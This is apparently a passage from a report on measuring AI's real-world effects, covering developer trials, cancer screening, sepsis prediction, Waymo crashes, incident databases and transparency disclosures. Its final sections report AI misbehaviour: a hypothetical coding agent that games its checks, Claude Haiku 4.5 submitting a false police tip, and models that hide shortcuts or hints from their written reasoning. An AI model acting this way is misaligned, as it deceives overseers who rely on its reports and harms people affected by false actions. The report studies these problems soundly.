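METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

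A programmer who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it. The work may also feel quicker because it takes less effort. People who used GPT-4o in the Oxford medical trial did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to recommend language models for medical purposes. All the Penda clinicians who answered a survey said that AI Consult had improved their care, and the physicians who rated the notes broadly agreed. A favourable impression can therefore be right, but it isn't a reliable measure of the benefit.

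AI tools improved quickly, so METR started another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

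Holding back tasks matters because the missing ones are probably those where AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time for five of ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 25%. If a programmer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the average saving on the remaining seven is only about 14%. Some participants also gave up on tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

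In the new trial, the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than these estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The trial suggests that the 19% slowdown no longer applied by late 2025, so people who still quote it as a fact about current tools are going well beyond the evidence.

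Other fields are likely to lose their control groups too. The control group in the Oxford trial mostly used search engines at a time when few searches returned an AI summary. A new trial would have to switch these summaries off, so its control group would no longer be using the web as people normally do. In the Kenyan trial, a software error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinicians in the control group, which affected 45 visits. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself so that programmers can't withhold any. Both should help, but we would learn less from set tasks about the work programmers would choose to do.

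### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women provides some of the clearest evidence of a benefit from AI. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer in each scan, and in most cases a single radiologist then read it with the software's help. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without increasing false alarms, according to the full results in Gommers and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026). Interim findings had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, 2026).

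How much the extra detection helped the women is less certain. Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If AI is catching dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

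A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming groups of equal size, suggests that ordinary screening found about 282 cancers for every 100 interval cancers in the control group. The AI group would have had about 363 cancers found at screening and 88 interval cancers. AI therefore found roughly 81 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 12. Some of the other 69 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may be valuable. Others might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up will help to show how many there were of each, and eventually whether fewer women die.

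This trial avoided several of the problems that affected the others. The women didn't have to describe anything to the software, nobody objected to the ordinary screening that the control group received, and later diagnoses provided a clear outcome. Few uses of chatbots have all these advantages.

### Rare harms and slow effects

Even large trials can miss rare but serious harms. In the Kenyan trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group went to hospital or died. Reviewers concluded that AI Consult had not caused any of these events, but so few events provide very little evidence about whether it prevents or causes them in general. If the tool prevented a fifth of such events, a trial would need nearly 100,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and somewhat more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu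 and colleagues estimate that a trial of this kind would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend theirs.

Most trials also end too soon to detect slow effects. The Oxford trial measured people's decisions immediately, and the Kenyan trial followed patients for two weeks. A clinician who diagnoses high blood pressure with AI Consult's help may prevent a stroke ten years later, but years of relying on the tool may also make clinicians worse at working without it. The Kenyan trial couldn't measure either effect, and Agweyu and colleagues mention both the short follow-up and the possible loss of skill.

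Loss of skill is a particular worry in education, where few of the many studies can show cause and effect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford University review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3%, could test whether AI had caused a change in learning. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A school deciding what to allow therefore needs trials of particular uses, and there are few of them.

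Longer trials would help detect slow effects, but the AI would be even more out of date by the time the results appeared. The Oxford results came out about 16 months after the last participant finished. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares testing AI with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026). The comparison is good, except that a medicine stays the same for decades, while a company may replace a chatbot's model several times a year. Some findings probably outlast the model, such as people's tendency to leave out symptoms, but how well a model compensates by asking questions can change with the next update.

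Penda's 2025 study suggests a way to get answers sooner. Penda was going to introduce AI Consult anyway, so it gave the tool first to a random half of its clinicians and mostly used records it already kept. It also ran the tool silently for the other half, which showed what warnings they would have seen. A company could introduce each new version of a chatbot in the same way and compare outcomes between the old and new versions. This would show whether an update helped, but if everyone already has some version of the product, it wouldn't show whether they would be better off without it.

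## Records, incident reports and surveys of systems in use

Most AI systems never go through a randomised trial. Evidence about their everyday use comes largely from hospital charts, crash reports, chat logs, news stories and payrolls, which people usually produce for other purposes. These records can cover far more people than any trial, but each tends to lack some of the information needed to judge benefit or harm.

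### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital records can show whether a prediction came true. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet scored how well the program ranked patients by risk at 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers checked it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite the same program for missing 67% of sepsis cases.

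In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic and the Michigan team defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic hadn't miscalculated, but it relied on billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise to matter to a hospital or its patients. Epic's program also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score at that point adds little. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

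How well Epic's sepsis model performs also depends on the hospital. Outside checks of the first version have produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). TechTarget describes a review of 22 outside checks of Epic's prediction tools in which the sepsis model averaged 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

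Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems that had all made this adjustment. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the first version at every site. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

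Even a program with a good score can raise many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the new study developed sepsis. With the alarm set to catch 60% of them, the program would flag about 25 of the 41, along with about 163 patients who did not develop it, so 13% of the flagged patients would have sepsis.

The 60% figure also depends on how the researchers counted. The program can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so they left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no result yet. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases, and counting them as misses lowers the figure to about 42%. The program also scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a patient as caught if any score before onset was high. Of the scores it gave at Michigan in the 12 hours before onset, only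 22% were high enough to trigger an alarm. The per-score figure is more useful than the per-patient one to a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alarm now, though the per-patient figure suits a hospital that wants a watchlist.

Once clinicians act on the predictions, the records change. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and lab cultures, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the program look more accurate. But if early treatment prevents sepsis, a correct alarm looks false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. They did not study whether the program reduced deaths, so a hospital can't tell from these results how many lives it saves.

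### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have an outcome that is easier to measure and a known amount of use. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to company figures in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo reports 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes over that distance where human drivers would have had about 1,023.

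The company's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They leave out freeways and anything other than passenger vehicles. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the mileage covers all the vehicles on the road. The average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate.

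The researchers then raise the human rate, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. They also weight it by where Waymo's cars drive, because a fleet that spends most of its time downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. On this measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also vary between neighbourhoods.

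The allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not fit these cities, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The researchers make no such allowance for crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo had 82% fewer of those.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Because two separate analyses had similar results for injuries, the benefit is very likely real.

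One objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re, that addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving models from 2018 to 2021. Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, alert drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

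The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because the cars on the road now may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo responds that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It doesn't yet compare deaths because there are too few of them, as one would expect from RAND's mileage calculation.

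### Closed freeway lanes

The 82% figure covers only surface streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and in April and May 2026 its cars repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the company had recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Waymo had already paused freeway trips, and it gradually resumed them from late July.

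The problem returned between 1 October and 9 November, when Waymo's cars had eleven more incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

Even if the 82% figure had included freeways, it probably would not have revealed this problem. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane, and that Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere. In 271 million miles, they would drive about 27,000 miles past closed lanes and have about two injury crashes there. Adding two crashes to 182 would barely change the average, even though the cars would be far more dangerous than people in that context. A count of injuries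 also leaves out cases where a car drives into a work site without hitting anyone.

The eleven incidents can't be turned into a failure rate either, because Waymo hasn't said how many closures its cars handled correctly. There is also no good count of how often people drive into closed lanes. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles justified its action by citing the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Whatever the rate, failures that recur after a repair are good evidence that the repair didn't work.

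### Usage logs

Chatbot companies have a very detailed record of use in their users' conversations. These are private and too numerous to read, so the companies have language models sort them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method. A model summarises each conversation without the private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. Analysts see only the groups that include enough different users.

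*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to match about four million conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of the conversations. A similar study from OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), found that only about 4% of messages were about programming and more than 70% had nothing to do with work. The companies attract different users, but the studies also used different categories, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results reflects a difference in use. Both studies were done before agents took over much of the coding work, so the shares have probably changed.

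Sorting errors matter most for rare subjects. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a medical emergency, and a model flags 90% of these but also 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it will flag 900 real emergencies and 9,990 false ones. The company would then report a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. The company can correct for this by having people check a sample of the model's decisions, but outsiders can't, because the companies control the data.

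A log records what people asked for and what they received, but rarely what happened next. Chatterji and colleagues tried to judge quality from whether the user's next message sounded satisfied. This is reasonable, but a user may stop typing either because they got the right answer or because they gave up. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026) includes estimates of whether Claude succeeded at each task. Claude makes these estimates from the conversation, so it can miss a mistake that the user discovered a week later. Programming is a partial exception, because the log often shows whether the code ran.

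### Incident reports

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from the public. Most are links to news stories, and editors group stories about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, uses software to find and sort news stories for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend on what journalists cover, so they are likely to include a driverless car that blocks a fire engine but will probably miss a chatbot that tells someone the wrong dose of a common medicine.

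These collections are useful for showing that a type of failure can happen and how it came about, and one well-documented case may be enough to justify a repair. They are much less useful for estimating how common a failure is. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that the harms from scams, blackmail and other criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how widespread or severe they are.

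To estimate the number of events from a number of reports, we have to know what share of events people report:

events = reports ÷ share reported

If people report 20% of events, 40 reports mean 200 events. If they report only 1%, the same 40 reports mean 4,000. Turning either number into a rate also requires the total amount of use:

| Share of events reported | Events behind 40 reports | Rate if there were 1 million uses | Rate if there were 100 million uses |
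|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 |

The highest of these rates is 2,000 times the lowest. A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. If reports double in a year, the system may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may have used it, or journalists may have taken more interest in it.

With two independent lists of incidents, researchers can estimate the total number, including those missing from both. Suppose one database has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents, so if the two were compiled independently, it probably contains about 30% of all incidents, which would make 100 in total. But databases that draw on the same newspapers tend to include the same incidents, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

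Mandatory reporting fills some of the gaps. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) went through the reports up to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged that only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50 and Zoox 10. Waymo's higher count doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't work out crash rates for the other companies.

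Adding mileage doesn't always make the figures comparable. California used to require companies that tested driverless cars to report their test miles and each time a human driver or the car itself ended automated driving. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads could therefore report a better rate than one that tested downtown, even if its cars were worse. Lin and colleagues want anyone who compares systems on such data to show that the outcome, the amount of use, the conditions and the way of recording events all match, a standard that few comparisons of chatbots would meet.

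An incident can also go unnoticed even when the developer has a record of it. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case in October along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

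No database could have included the false tip in August, because nobody had yet connected it to an AI system. Anthropic was running the model itself and employs people to study this kind of behavior, but a small business whose AI agent sent a false report might never find out. The share of such events that reach a database could well be closer to 1% than to 20%.

### A survey of scientists

Surveys can reach people whose use of AI leaves no public record. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half said they used it every day.

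This is good evidence that many scientists find AI useful, but weaker evidence of how many hours it saves them. They had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Scientists who like AI may also have been more willing to take part. Google sells AI products, which is another reason to want a measurement that doesn't rely on opinion.

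The survey also asked about backlogs of untested hypotheses, which are closer to a measure of scientific output. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. With 637 answers, chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. If so, saving seven hours on reading and writing might lead to few extra discoveries until laboratories can run more experiments.

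### Young workers

Labour statistics avoid the problem of self-report, since a payroll shows whether someone has a job. It doesn't show why, and studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI is costing young people work:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
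- In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

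The countries may really differ, but the choice of comparison group could produce much of the contrast. Suppose the number of young people in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90. If the number in other jobs rises from 100 to 111 over the same period, employment in exposed jobs ends up 19% lower than in other jobs. If the number in other jobs instead falls from 100 to 92, the gap is only 2%. Exposed jobs lose ten young workers in both cases, so a large gap can reflect growth in other jobs, such as nursing, as well as losses to AI.

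AI can also change employment in the comparison group. If five of those ten workers take jobs in that group, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap overstates how many young people are out of work. If AI reduces hiring in both groups, the gap understates the loss. The Canadian result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, though a fall across all kinds of jobs more naturally suggests a weak economy.

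Hiring can also fall while headcount barely changes. An employer with 1,000 young staff might lose 200 and hire 200 each year. If it cuts permanent hiring by 10%, it will have 980 after a year, a fall of 2%, which is easy to miss in a survey. If it fills those 20 places with temporary workers, headcount won't change. The French findings are thus consistent with each other, and with an early effect that reaches new applicants before it shows up in total headcount.

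ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, so software jobs might have declined even without AI. Comparing workers of different ages in the same company controls for shocks that affect the whole company, but not for a downturn in which employers stop hiring beginners first.

These studies also sort jobs by their exposure to AI, which usually means how many of a job's tasks AI could do. Two employers can have equally exposed staff even if only one has bought any AI. Linking payrolls to records of which companies adopted AI, and when, would give a more direct test, though companies that adopt early may already have been planning to hire fewer beginners.

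## What developers disclose and what models' explanations reveal

The companies that build AI models hold much of the information missing from public records, including how many conversations their chatbots have, what text they used for training, and which version is running. Outsiders need these facts to work out failure rates and interpret benchmark scores. Each company decides how much of this to publish, except where a law requires disclosure.

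### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored AI companies on what they publish about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many products can run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

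The final average was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Companies disclosed far more about their rules for users than about how they made their models or what happened after release:

| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as its size and languages | 15% |
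| Usage data, such as the number of queries and where they come from | 25% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% |
| Impact, such as which products and organisations use the model | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

Some of these gaps make published test results hard to interpret. Twelve of the 13 companies reported how capable their models were, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. The companies also gave no detailed figures on how much people used their models.

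IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions, but IBM probably has less to lose from disclosure than some other developers. It sells mainly to businesses, which often want to know what went into a model before they build on it. IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, which is small for this industry. A competitor would gain much more from learning how OpenAI or Google trains its largest models than from learning how IBM trained Granite.

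A company that publishes a model's weights may disclose little else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against equating open weights with transparency. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released the weights of the models scored, but received only 31, 32 and 26 points for transparency.

### Comparing 2024 with 2025

The 17-point fall in the average overstates how much companies' behavior changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from old ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

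The list of companies also changed. The four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. The nine scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of only about six points. The harder questions may explain some of that fall. Seven of the nine scored lower, with Mistral losing 37 points and Meta 29, but IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

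The scores are also hard to compare because companies wrote some of the underlying reports and researchers wrote others. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for the other six companies from public sources, and these scored about half as high. Companies that write their own reports can include facts that outsiders couldn't find. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their 2025 scores, though declining to submit a report is also a way of disclosing less.

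Some companies have stopped publishing facts they used to disclose, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 indicators, all about pre-training, to 41 releases with public weights. Of the 24 releases it compared with their predecessors, 11 scored lower, six scored higher and seven scored the same.

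Some of those losses may appear only because developers didn't repeat old information, since Islam and Zaman counted earlier documents only if the developer said they still applied. Their sample also excludes models with secret weights, such as those behind ChatGPT. Disclosure probably declined, but by much less than 17 points.

The latest edition listed on the Index's website is from December 2025. It scored models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since replaced several times, so it is weak evidence about what those companies disclose today.

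### Impacts and silent updates

The nonprofit Partnership on AI studied what companies publish about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers, nine of which are also in the Index, and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It examines whether the providers share usage information, support research on social effects, report incidents and policy violations, and share users' feedback. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), two researchers divided these practices into 19 more specific activities.

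Between 2025 and 2026, the leading providers made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other practices. The remaining providers made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown.

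A disclosure can also go out of date without anyone outside the company noticing, because the company can make a "silent update", an unannounced change to the system's behavior. The company might alter a safety filter, revise the standing instructions, or send some requests to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell other businesses access to their models. All nine label their models with versions or dates, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety report.

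For instance, DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. Its change log recorded the move to version 2.5, but a researcher who relied on the name alone could still have mixed results from different models. Abraham and Bucknall could study only what is visible from outside, so their work does not show how often silent updates happen.

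### The case for secrecy

Companies gave the Index several reasons for withholding information. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers. It also worried that describing its training data would help people plant harmful text in it. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold their data sources because listing them could help copyright holders sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

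The strength of these reasons depends on what a company is withholding. Privacy is an excellent reason not to publish conversations, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, but it is a poor reason to withhold totals. Partnership on AI concludes that providers that host their own services can track usage without compromising privacy. Security is a good reason to hide the details of a filter that attackers want to get around. But eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much detail reduces security little or not at all.

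Developers can most convincingly claim trade secrecy for the exact mix of their training data, which a competitor could copy. A competitor would probably gain little from learning how many of a benchmark's questions appeared in that data, but outsiders need that number to interpret the model's score.

Secrecy also shifts assessment from the company to its customers. Suppose a hospital in Addis Ababa is considering a chatbot for patients who speak Amharic. Knowing how much Amharic the model was trained on would help, but only two of the 41 releases Islam and Zaman examined adequately disclosed the mix of languages. The hospital would have to run its own tests, and so would every other hospital with the same question.

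### What the law requires

The European Union and California already require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure, so most of the documentation stays with the companies, their business customers and regulators. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these developers' duties under the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

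Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and mark AI-generated content. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported an agreement to delay the marking duty, but the delay ended on 2 December 2026. The stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, have not yet taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says recent amendments moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

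One of California's two relevant laws, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must include the data's sources, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, but the law firm Jones Walker stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, according to the legal researcher Hattingh.

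The other law is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53). It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that they may remove details to protect trade secrets or security. Assessments of risks from a company's internal use of its models go only to the state. So do reports of critical safety incidents, which companies must usually file within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

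New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) and creates a state office to receive incident reports. Congress could still override such laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would do so.

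SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on catastrophes, and the data summaries describe a model's training data, not its outputs. Probably none of these rules would require a company to report that its chatbot often gave parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine. A company can comply with all of them without publishing how often its models make errors or how much people use them.

### Written reasoning

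Even if a company published everything it had, people would still struggle to follow how a large model reaches its answers, because the model is so complex. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can help, because a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble.

Suppose two coding agents are asked to repair the same program, and software scores each result by running ten checks. One agent repairs the program, while the other writes code that recognises the checks and returns the expected results. Both score ten out of ten, but the second agent's program will fail when customers use it. If that agent's reasoning mentions the trick, a reader can catch it before that happens.

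However, the reasoning is only more text from the model, and it can leave out things that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse.

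Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed these, and could have mistaken the 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts for a success.

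Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Outsiders can interpret a model's reasoning properly only if they know whether its developer penalised it, so this is also worth disclosing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish on the subject. Its scores are partly a matter of judgement because it defined only the top and bottom of its five-point scale. The disclosure it found most notable was in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first standard release to report how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring.

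An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while silence is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Reading internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They often record these numbers for two kinds of text, such as true and false statements, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, the numbers contain information about truth. The model may not be using that information, so researchers change the numbers and see whether the model's answers change too. Such methods can reveal things that outcome tests miss and that don't appear in the model's writing, such as whether Claude Mythos 5.2 internally represented an audit as a test.

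In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors on its products based on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

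A translation can also read well and be wrong, so someone has to check it against what the model does. It is hard to say how quickly these methods are improving across the industry, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised data for tracking explainability over time.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

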